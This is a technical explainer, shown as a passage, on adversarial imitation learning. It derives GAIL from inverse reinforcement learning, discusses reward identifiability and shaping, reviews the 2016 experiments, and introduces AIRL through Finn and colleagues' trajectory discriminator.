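# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and generative adversarial imitation learning: what each recovers and how well each imitates

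## Background: copying an expert or inferring what the expert wants

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it, without receiving any score for its own attempts. Two imitation learning methods, GAIL and AIRL, train a policy (the rule by which the program picks its actions) against a classifier that separates the expert's data from the program's own. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which aims only to learn a policy that behaves like the expert. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which gives the classifier a special form from which one can extract a reward function, a numerical account of what the expert was trying to achieve.

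The two papers disagree about whether inferring a reward makes imitation less efficient. Ho and Ermon observed that researchers often judge methods that infer a cost function (a reward with its sign flipped) by how well the resulting policy acts. If the only aim is to act like the expert, they asked, "why, then, must we learn a cost function", when doing so can take a great deal of computation and still leaves the learner without a policy? Fu and colleagues compared AIRL and GAIL on four simulated control tasks and called the performance difference "negligible". They took this as evidence against the belief that inferring a reward is less efficient.

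In that comparison, AIRL learned a reward that could depend on the action as well as the state, because Fu and colleagues were not trying to reuse the reward elsewhere. When they tested reuse in environments that worked differently, the version that succeeded learned a reward that depends only on the state, and it scored lower than the other version on all four imitation tasks. So the evidence that AIRL can learn a reward without imitating less well comes from a different version than the evidence that the reward is useful.

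### States, actions and returns

A cyclist's ride home from work can be modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state $s$ is the junction she has reached, and the action $a$ is to turn left, turn right or go straight on. The dynamics $T(s'|s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ after she takes action $a$ in state $s$. Going straight nearly always brings her to the next junction, though a level crossing sometimes holds her where she is. The reward $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step, such as minus one per minute with a further penalty on roads full of lorries. The MDP also includes a starting point and a discount factor. Her policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action at each junction.

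The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a ride is $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward three steps ahead is multiplied by 0.729. Reinforcement learning (RL) searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return.

One more quantity matters a good deal later on. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

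$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

where the probabilities are those of a ride on which the cyclist follows $\pi$. Her expected return is then just $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Two riders with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every reward on states and actions, including one that nobody has written down. Ho and Ermon also use an older result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, which one recovers by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for that state. Matching the expert's occupancy measure is thus a complete definition of imitation, and it makes no mention of a reward.

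### Behavioural cloning and compounding errors

Behavioural cloning (BC), the simplest way to imitate an expert, fits a policy to the expert's state-action pairs by supervised learning, without running the policy during training. The data cover only the states the expert visited, so one mistake can take the learner to a state with no data, where further mistakes are more likely.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the standard estimate of how much reward a cloned policy loses relative to the expert, then revises it. Suppose the cloned policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps in the expert's own trajectories, and an episode lasts $H$ steps. The chance that the policy leaves the expert's trajectory at some point is at most $\varepsilon H$. If it does, it can lose the reward from all the steps that follow, which is up to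 $H$ if each step is worth at most 1. The expected loss is therefore at most of order $\varepsilon H^2$, and it is that large in some MDPs with only three states.

Foster and colleagues show that the growth with episode length $H$ falls from quadratic to linear if training penalises the policy by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, provided that the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. If the total reward of an episode also has a fixed range, the dependence on $H$ disappears. If the expert randomises and there is a reward at every step, the growth is still quadratic in the worst case. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the normalised loss did not grow with $H$.

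Continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, are harder to imitate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the dynamics are stable, meaning that the system damps small disturbances when left to itself. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that the milder results for discrete actions do not carry over because they require the learner to estimate the expert's policy in an information-theoretic distance, which is infeasible in continuous control even when the expert is deterministic. GAIL and AIRL became known for their results on simulated robots with continuous actions, so the old objection to BC still applies to the kind of task they are known for. Exponential growth is a worst case, though, and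 it did not occur with the walking robot of Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions.

GAIL and AIRL address the problem by letting the learner act in the environment during training. When the learner makes mistakes, the classifier marks the resulting state-action pairs as unlike the expert's, and the policy learns to avoid them or recover. Unlike BC, both methods require interaction with the environment, but they need no further help from the expert. Interactive methods such as DAgger (2011) do need it, because the expert labels the states the learner reaches.

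### Inverse reinforcement learning has too many answers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same recordings and infers a reward function that explains them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in this form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). If a bridge on the cyclist's route closes, a copy of her policy keeps turning towards the bridge, but a learner that has her reward can plan another way home. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey covering machine learning and econometrics, Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application of IRL they know of, which is also to route choice. A team fitted a preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

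However, the recordings do not determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Even excluding that degenerate case, a preference for quiet streets and a preference for short ones may explain the cyclist's route equally well.

A count in the style of Rawat and Rust shows that even unlimited data do not fully determine the reward. Suppose the cyclist has three actions at each of ten junctions, and we know her exact action probabilities, the dynamics and the discount factor. Her policy contains 20 free numbers, because the three probabilities at each junction must sum to one, while a reward on state-action pairs contains 30. The remaining ten numbers, one per junction, cannot be determined from any quantity of demonstrations in that town. Finite data leave even more ambiguity. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum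 Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards may differ only at states the expert never visited, and that this difference can still change which policy is optimal.

### The maximum causal entropy model

To say anything about the expert's reward, one needs an assumption about how reward turns into behaviour. GAIL and AIRL both build on the maximum causal entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and co-workers developed around 2010. It assumes that the expert maximises

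$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big],\qquad H(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s).$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when the policy always takes the same action in a state and largest when it picks uniformly at random. With this bonus, the modeled expert usually takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones, so the model allows for occasional mistakes in the recordings.

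Causal entropy counts the randomness in the expert's choices, given what the expert knows at the time, but not the randomness of the dynamics. Gleave and Toyer illustrate why this matters with an agent that chooses between a sure path to a goal and a shortcut that half the time ends in a state with a reward of −100. A model based on the entropy of whole trajectories treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can secure at a fixed penalty of $\log 2$. For a small enough discount factor, it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return. The two kinds of entropy are equal when the dynamics are deterministic.

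The solution of the model uses "soft" versions of two standard quantities. The soft Q-function is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, with later entropy bonuses included, and the soft value is the value of being in $s$ at all:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma E_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a).$$

Here is where the logarithm comes from. In state $s$ the expert chooses probabilities that maximise $\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)]$. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives $\pi(a|s)\propto\exp Q(s,a)$. Putting this back into the sum gives a maximum of exactly $V(s)$, and $\exp V(s)$ is also the constant that normalises the probabilities. Hence

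$$\pi(a|s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big),\qquad \log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)=A(s,a).$$

The advantage $A$ of an action is its $Q$ minus the policy's value $V$ in that state. Suppose the cyclist reaches a junction where turning left has a $Q$ of 2 and turning right has a $Q$ of 1. Then $V=\log(e^2+e)\approx 2.31$, so the advantages are −0.31 for left and −1.31 for right. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the cyclist turns left (0.73) and right (0.27).

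The identity between $\log\pi$ and the advantage depends on the model of the expert. If the entropy bonus has weight $\sigma$ instead of 1, the advantage is $\sigma\log\pi$, and if the expert does not randomise as the model assumes, the identity fails. Rawat and Rust note that economists derived the same formulas from dynamic discrete choice models. In these models people choose deterministically, but the observer cannot see part of their reward. Under a suitable distribution for the unseen part, their choices look exactly like $\exp(Q-V)$. This makes the formula more plausible for people who do not value randomness for its own sake, but it requires an assumption about what the observer cannot see.

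Fitting a reward to demonstrations under this model alternates between two steps. The first solves the soft equations for the current reward. The second adjusts the reward's parameters to give more reward to what the expert does and less to what the model's own policy does. The steps repeat until the expert and the policy agree on average. Ho and Ermon objected to the computation this takes, because every round includes a complete planning problem. In its classic form, the procedure also needs explicit dynamics and a set of states small enough to enumerate.

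### Reward shaping

The ten leftover numbers of the cyclist's reward have a simple interpretation. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied changes to a reward of the form

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. They proved that such a change, called reward shaping, leaves the optimal policy as it was. Let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the cyclist's home. With $\gamma$ near 1 the extra term pays her for every street that brings her closer and charges her for every street that takes her away. Added up over a ride with the discounts applied, the terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where she started and on nothing she does. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling by a positive constant, any other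 kind of change can spoil the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

The result also holds in the maximum causal entropy model. Gleave and Toyer show that shaping lowers $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, which leaves the advantage, and hence every action probability, unchanged. Demonstrations from one environment therefore carry no information about $\Phi$.

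An extreme case deserves attention, because it keeps coming back in the study of AIRL. Take $\log\pi(a|s)$ itself as the reward. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator: it fits the observed behaviour perfectly and makes that behaviour optimal. Writing out the advantage shows what it consists of,

$$\log\pi(a|s)=r(s,a)+\gamma E_{s'}[V(s')]-V(s),$$

which is the true reward, shaped with the expert's own value function as the potential. Anyone who has the policy already has this reward. A method can return a reward that explains the expert flawlessly and have learned nothing beyond the policy.

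The defect in such a reward appears when the dynamics change. Shaping is harmless under any dynamics as long as the extra term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. But a reward that depends only on the current state and action has to build in where the action led under the original dynamics. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with deterministic dynamics, where the shaped reward contains $\gamma\Phi(T(s,a))$. If the dynamics change from $T$ to $T'$, this term no longer cancels. The cyclist's shaped reward for turning left included the progress that the bridge used to bring, so it still favors the turn after the closure.

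### Training against a classifier

Both methods borrow their training scheme from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and co-workers introduced in 2014 and which became well known for producing images. A generator turns random noise into samples. A discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Training alternates between the two: the discriminator learns to classify real and generated samples correctly, then the generator shifts its output towards whatever the discriminator rates as real. For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator is

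$$D(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

and when the two distributions coincide it outputs ½ everywhere, since nothing is left to tell them apart. In GAIL and AIRL the policy takes the generator's place and state-action pairs (or transitions) take the place of images, with the expert's recordings as the real data.

A policy's samples also depend on the environment, whose dynamics the learner does not know, so it cannot differentiate the discriminator's output back through them. Both methods instead turn that output into a reward and pass it to an ordinary RL algorithm. Three such algorithms recur in the experiments:

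- Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits each update so that the new policy's action probabilities stay close to the old ones, on average over the states just visited. Both original papers build on it.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets a similar effect more cheaply, by removing the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in a single update.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a soft Q-function from a store of past experience and pulls the policy towards $\exp Q$, which usually takes fewer steps in the environment.

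### Three questions about the result

Most published experiments test whether the trained policy matches the expert. Researchers run the policy in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations and measure its return under the true reward, which they hid from the learner. Fu and colleagues concede that such a comparison is in a sense "testing on the training set". Their finding that AIRL and GAIL differ negligibly applies only to this kind of test.

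A learned reward may fail to train a new policy even when the original policy imitated the expert perfectly. To test this, one freezes the reward, discards the policy and trains a new one from a random start in the same environment. The reward may fail because the classifier and the original policy changed together during training, so a reward that was good enough to guide that policy through the states it visited may mislead a new policy that visits others. GAIL's discriminator fails this test in principle because, as Fu and colleagues note, it outputs ½ for every state and action at the ideal end of training, and a constant reward gives a new policy nothing to learn from.

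The hardest requirement for a reward is that it still works when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues tested this by moving a wall in a maze, and by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant", before training new policies on the frozen reward. The trivial reward $\log\pi(a|s)$ shows that the three questions can have different answers. It comes with a perfect copy of the cyclist and can train an equally good second copy in the unchanged town, but once the bridge is shut, both copies would ride to the riverbank if they followed this reward.

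## How generative adversarial imitation learning copies an expert

Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from the older two-stage method, which infers a cost function from demonstrations and then runs reinforcement learning on it. They worked out which policy this method produces and found that it can be described without the cost function, as the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's under some measure of closeness. They then looked for a measure of closeness that a neural network could estimate, which led to the classifier in GAIL.

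### From a learned cost to a matched occupancy measure

Let $c(s,a)$ be a cost, $\rho_E$ the expert's occupancy measure and $H(\pi)$ the discounted sum of the policy's entropies along a trajectory. The second stage of the route is reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus:

$$\mathrm{RL}(c)=\arg\min_\pi\Big[-H(\pi)+\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)\Big].$$

The first stage picks the cost:

$$\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)=\arg\max_c\Big[-\psi(c)+\min_\pi\Big(-H(\pi)+\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)\Big)-\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,c(s,a)\Big].$$

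A cost function $c$ scores well if it assigns low cost to the expert's behaviour and high cost to every other policy's. The regulariser $\psi$ is a penalty on cost functions. Ho and Ermon allow $c$ to be any function of state and action, so without a penalty $c$ could overfit a small set of recordings.

Both stages work on the same expression, $-H(\pi)-\psi(c)+\sum(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)\,c$. The first maximises it over $c$, assuming that the policy will then minimise it, and the second finds the minimising policy. If the order of the two operations makes no difference, one can hold the policy fixed and maximise over $c$ first. The result of that maximisation is the convex conjugate of $\psi$,

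$$\psi^*(x)=\max_c\Big[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Big],$$

and the cost drops out of the problem. This is Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2:

$$\mathrm{RL}\circ\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)=\arg\min_\pi\Big[-H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)\Big].$$

The order does not matter because the problem is convex when written in terms of occupancy measures instead of policies. Any mixture of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable, and the negative entropy is strictly convex in $\rho$. The expression therefore has a saddle point, which is a policy and a cost such that no other policy lowers the expression and no other cost raises it. IRL finds this cost, and reinforcement learning on it finds the policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reviewer of Ho and Ermon's paper complained that it was unclear whether the theory carries over to continuous spaces, which most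 of the experiments use.

### Exact matching fails on finite data

The simplest regulariser is a constant. Its conjugate is infinite unless $\rho_\pi-\rho_E$ is zero everywhere, so the policy must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. The problem is then to maximise entropy subject to one constraint per state-action pair, $\rho(s,a)=\rho_E(s,a)$, and the costs are the constraints' Lagrange multipliers.

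The cost of turning left at a junction goes up if the learner makes that turn more often than the cyclist did, and down if it makes the turn less often. When the costs are right, the learner's best plan is to ride exactly as she does. In optimisation terms, the policy solves the primal problem and the costs solve its dual. Classic IRL is slow to find these costs because it solves a full planning problem in every round.

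Exact matching also fails with real data. A few recorded rides leave most state-action pairs with a count of zero, so the constraints forbid the learner to do anything the cyclist didn't do on those rides. If, by chance, the level crossing held her up on three of ten recorded rides but does so on only one in twenty in the long run, no policy can reproduce the recorded frequencies. A large environment also has far too many state-action pairs to give each its own constraint.

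Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that a policy whose state-action occupancy measure exactly equals $\rho_E$ agrees with the expert in every state the expert visits, but may differ anywhere else. Such differences are harmless for a lone cyclist in an unchanged town, since her copy never reaches the other states. In games with several players they can be serious, because an opponent can steer the copy into states the expert never visited. The paper gives an example in which the resulting loss is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective length of the game.

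An older remedy, apprenticeship learning, restricts the costs to combinations of a few hand-chosen features. The regulariser is then zero for costs in this class and infinite for all others. The learner only has to do as well as the expert under the worst cost in the class, which is feasible in large environments. However, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) explain in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the method has to encode all its information about the expert in a cost from this class. If the true cost lies outside the class, some of that information is lost, and the learner is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert.

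### The regulariser that turns into a classifier

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows almost any cost function but does not demand exact matching. They proposed

$$\psi_{GA}(c)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,g(c(s,a)),\qquad g(x)=-x-\log(1-e^x),$$

for costs that are negative everywhere, and an infinite penalty for all others. The function $g$ is smallest at $x=-\log 2\approx-0.69$. It shoots up as the cost of an expert action approaches zero, the highest value allowed, and grows by about one unit per unit in the other direction. The penalty is an average over the expert's own data, so it adapts to whatever demonstrations one has.

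This looks arbitrary until one computes the conjugate. For a single state-action pair, the quantity to maximise is

$$(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)\,c-\rho_E\,g(c)=\rho_\pi\,c+\rho_E\log(1-e^c).$$

Since $c$ is negative, we can write it as $\log(1-D)$ for some $D$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$\psi^*_{GA}(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)=\max_D\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_\pi(s,a)\log(1-D(s,a))+\rho_E(s,a)\log D(s,a)\Big].$$

This is the standard training objective of a classifier that outputs the probability $D$ that a state-action pair came from the expert. So the maximisation over cost functions has become the training of a discriminator. (The construction is more general: Ho and Ermon show that any strictly decreasing convex classification loss gives a regulariser in the same way. GAIL uses the logistic loss.)

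The best discriminator is $D=\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. If we put it back into the objective and write $m$ for the average of the two occupancy measures, we get, up to a constant,

$$D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)=D_{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m)+D_{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,m).$$

Here $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$. The sum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two measures are equal. The usual definition has a factor of ½ in front of each term, and $\rho$ needs a factor of $1-\gamma$ to be a probability distribution, but neither factor changes which policy minimises the divergence. GAIL's full objective is to minimise $D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)-\lambda H(\pi)$, where $\lambda\ge 0$ is the weight of the entropy bonus.

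The divergence is finite even when the two measures do not overlap, so an unrecorded action now carries a bounded penalty. With finite data, a sufficiently flexible classifier could still memorise the recordings and label everything else "learner". Using a modest neural network as the classifier helps because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, which lets the learner do things close to what the expert did.

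### One round of training

The algorithm starts with a random policy and a random discriminator and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, which raises $\log D$ on the expert's pairs and $\log(1-D)$ on the learner's.
3. Take one TRPO step on the policy, with $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward.

The third step scores an action by the discounted sum of rewards that follow it, not only by the discriminator's output for the action itself. If a turn looks like something the cyclist would do but leads to a street she never rides, the later rewards are low and the policy learns to avoid the turn. BC has no signal about where an action leads. Each round of GAIL takes less computation than a round of classic IRL because it makes a single policy update instead of solving a full planning problem. The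 drawback is that the discriminator is never quite the best one for the current policy, so training only approximately minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

At the junction, the cyclist turns left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27. For simplicity, this example assumes that the learner reaches the junction as often as she does. If the learner turns each way with probability 0.5, the best discriminator outputs 0.59 for left and 0.35 for right. The rewards are then 0.90 for left and 0.43 for right, so the learner shifts towards left. If it goes too far and turns left 90% of the time, the rewards become 0.59 for left and 1.31 for right, and it shifts back. The order of the rewards reverses even though the cyclist's preference for left stays the same, because the reward depends on how her behaviour differs from the current learner's.

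### Which label the discriminator predicts

In Ho and Ermon's 2016 paper, $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the *learner*, and the policy step minimises the cost $\log D$. This account follows most later work in using $D$ for the probability that the pair came from the expert, so its formulas are the reverse of theirs. Replacing their $D$ with $1-D$ gives the cost $\log(1-D)$, and flipping the sign gives the reward $-\log(1-D)$.

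The formula is easy to copy without making either change. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), a paper on training agents to follow instructions, corrects this mistake. An earlier version gave the "GAIL-style reward" as $\log D$, when the proper translation was $-\log(1-D)$.

Both formulas are in use all the same. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) lists them as the two common choices for GAIL. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, explain why researchers who train adversarial networks often prefer $\log D$: the original form gives very little training signal when the discriminator can easily tell the two sources apart. They add the two together, which gives the logit. *TAD* (2026),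 a method for distilling robot policies from a teacher's trajectories, rewards its student with the logit too. The values for three outputs of the discriminator are:

| Reward | $D=0.1$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| logit | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rank individual state-action pairs in the same order, but their sums over an episode can favour different policies. This is partly because, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out, an always-positive reward encourages the agent to prolong the episode.

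### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic problems with few variables, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo, and the hardest was a humanoid with 376 observed quantities and 17 controls. They used TRPO to train an expert on each task's true cost function, then recorded small sets of the expert's trajectories, with about 50 state-action pairs per trajectory. On most of the MuJoCo tasks, the smallest set had four trajectories, or about 200 pairs.

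Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning (BC) and two apprenticeship learning algorithms. The normalised scores below are computed from their mean returns on the MuJoCo tasks, using the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations. The Reacher scores are for GAIL without an entropy bonus.

| Task | Trajectories | BC, smallest set | GAIL, smallest set | BC, largest set | GAIL, largest set |
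|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 to 25 | −0.04 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Hopper | 4 to 25 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 4 to 25 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 4 to 25 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Humanoid | 80 to 240 | 0.13 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 1.08 |
| Reacher | 4 to 18 | 0.82 | −0.61 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Apart from Reacher, GAIL scored at least 0.7 on every MuJoCo task with every set of demonstrations, and on Humanoid it matched the expert with each of the three sets. BC needed far more data on HalfCheetah and Hopper and never reached 0.6 on Humanoid. The apprenticeship algorithms did reasonably well on Hopper but were worse than random actions on Ant. On the classic tasks, BC did badly with a single trajectory. Its average return on the cart and pole was 72, while GAIL matched the expert's 200. The better of the two apprenticeship algorithms was always close to GAIL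 on the classic tasks. In Ho and Ermon's results, one of the apprenticeship algorithms ties with GAIL on the cart and pole and is slightly ahead in several other cases, although they write that GAIL always beat the other methods on these tasks.

The result was reversed on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. With four trajectories, BC came close to the expert, while GAIL did worse than random. An entropy bonus with $\lambda=10^{-3}$ raised GAIL's score to 0.28, still far below BC's 0.82. The two methods were about level with 11 trajectories, and BC was ahead again with 18. Ho and Ermon used the entropy bonus only on this task, although it is prominent in the theory.

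The evidence is weaker for the harder tasks. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven training runs on Reacher and the classic tasks, but for the other five they report only the spread over 50 trajectories, which does not show how much the result would vary between training runs. One reviewer complained that the evaluation became "more coarse the more interesting the problem is", and another that it neglected the effect of random initialisation. The gaps on HalfCheetah and Humanoid are too large to be explained by variation between runs. But I would not read much into GAIL's 0.73 on Walker, where the standard deviation was more than half the mean.

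GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the environment. On most of the MuJoCo tasks it trained for 500 rounds with 50,000 state-action pairs in each, or 25 million in total, and Humanoid took 75 million. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the expert from the true cost function. GAIL therefore saves demonstrations but not time in the environment, which makes it much more attractive in a simulator than on a physical robot. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a policy trained with BC to speed up training.

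### What is left in the discriminator

If training succeeds completely, the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, and $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$ is ½ for every state-action pair that either of them visits. The logit is then zero and the reward is $\log 2$ for all of these pairs. The objective does not constrain $D$ on pairs that neither visits. A constant reward is the degenerate case again, in which every policy is optimal.

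With a constant regulariser, the costs encode the expert's preferences when the match is exact, because they have to differ to counter the entropy bonus's pull towards random behaviour. GAIL without an entropy bonus has no such pull, so its costs can level out. If the bonus's weight $\lambda$ is positive, the policy generally settles a little short of an exact match and the discriminator's output still varies. But Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on eight of their nine tasks. Finn and colleagues write that the cost stays implicit in the discriminator and "cannot be recovered", so GAIL's user discards the discriminator and keeps the policy.

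Real training does not reach this limit. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tested this on a humanoid walking task with AMP, a relative of GAIL for animating characters. The experimenters trained the policy for up to five million samples, paused it, and retrained the discriminator against the paused policy. The discriminator soon distinguished the policy's motions from the expert's almost perfectly. So a discriminator that seems unable to tell them apart during training may simply be lagging behind a changing policy.

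An undecided discriminator is therefore weak evidence of a good copy. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top game in which players hit a ball with magnetic pegs, reports a GAIL discriminator with an accuracy of 55 to 60% and a loss of about 0.68, where pure guessing gives 0.69. The policy still played poorly. The experimenters then varied the distance between peg and ball. Although the discriminator's logits covered only a narrow range, they ranked the positions perfectly by proximity, a feature that the expert's reward had included. The paper suggests that such a probe could replace some hand-tuning of rewards even when the discriminator is unusable as a reward.

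A discriminator frozen in the middle of training can thus serve as a surrogate reward, but what it contains depends on when one freezes it. At its best, the logit equals $\log\rho_E(s,a)-\log\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which is high where the expert goes more often than the learner of that moment. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, saved GAIL's discriminator every five rounds on HalfCheetah. They then applied each saved copy to data from a separate policy, which they had trained on the true reward and recorded at every stage from clumsy to skilled. The early discriminators were better at recognising clumsy behaviour as not the expert's. The final one failed to do so, and it gave clumsy behaviour a *higher* reward than skilled behaviour. (Luo and colleagues rescaled each discriminator's rewards to run from 0 to 1, so this comparison is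 about their order and not their size.)

Luo and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while training on new data. By the end of training, the discriminator has long been comparing the expert with a learner that is nearly as good, and it has lost its ability to judge a beginner's behavior. A new policy trained from scratch starts as a beginner, so the final discriminator may mislead it from the first step. To address this, Luo and colleagues average the rewards from discriminators saved throughout training.

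## How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning changes the discriminator

The logit of GAIL's discriminator mixes the expert's behaviour with the current learner's, and it goes to zero once the two behave alike. But part of the learner's contribution is already known, because the policy network outputs the action probabilities $\pi(a|s)$. AIRL puts $\pi(a|s)$ directly into the discriminator's formula and trains a network only for the rest. Finn and colleagues had proposed the same change a year earlier for a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories.

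### A discriminator for whole trajectories

Finn and colleagues start from an older form of maximum entropy IRL, in which the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ rises exponentially with its total reward. Under deterministic dynamics,

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp R_\theta(\tau),\qquad R_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t).$$

(They write costs where this account uses rewards.) To fit the reward, one chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. This is difficult because the probabilities depend on the constant $Z$, the sum of $\exp R_\theta(\tau)$ over every trajectory the environment allows, which one can compute exactly only in small environments with known dynamics.

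Guided cost learning, an IRL algorithm from 2016, estimates $Z$ by importance sampling. It draws trajectories from a policy with density $q(\tau)$ and averages $\exp R_\theta(\tau)/q(\tau)$ over them. The estimate is poor if the policy rarely produces the trajectories with high reward, so the algorithm keeps training the policy to produce them. It also adds the demonstrations to the sample.

Finn and colleagues noticed that a discriminator can do the same job. The best discriminator between the expert's trajectories and the policy's is $p/(p+q)$. An ordinary adversarial network has to learn this whole expression, but here $q$ is known, so they filled it in and modelled only $p$:

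$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\frac{1}{Z}\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{\frac{1}{Z}\exp R_\theta(\tau)+q(\tau)}.$$

The logit is then $R_\theta(\tau)-\log Z-\log q(\tau)$. In code, this is an ordinary classifier with a trainable bias for $\log Z$ and with $\log q(\tau)$ subtracted from its logit. If the dynamics are random, the same transition probabilities appear in $p$ and $q$ and cancel, so the logit can be computed without knowing them.

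Finn and colleagues prove that training this classifier amounts to guided cost learning. The $Z$ that minimises the classification loss is the importance sampling estimate, and the gradient for $\theta$ is the same as in guided cost learning. The policy's objective becomes total reward plus entropy. The best $R_\theta$ also no longer depends on the policy, because once $\frac{1}{Z}\exp R_\theta$ equals the expert's density, the discriminator is optimal against every $q$. Finn and colleagues expected this to make training more stable but ran no experiments.

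Fu and colleagues named the method GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning) and, as far as they knew, were the first to implement it. It failed on all but the simplest of their four imitation tasks when it had the same number of samples as AIRL and GAIL. They blame the high variance that comes from working with whole trajectories.

The variance comes from the importance weight of a trajectory, which is a product of one ratio per step. As a rough example, suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so one trajectory can easily have twenty times the weight of another, and a few trajectories dominate the average.

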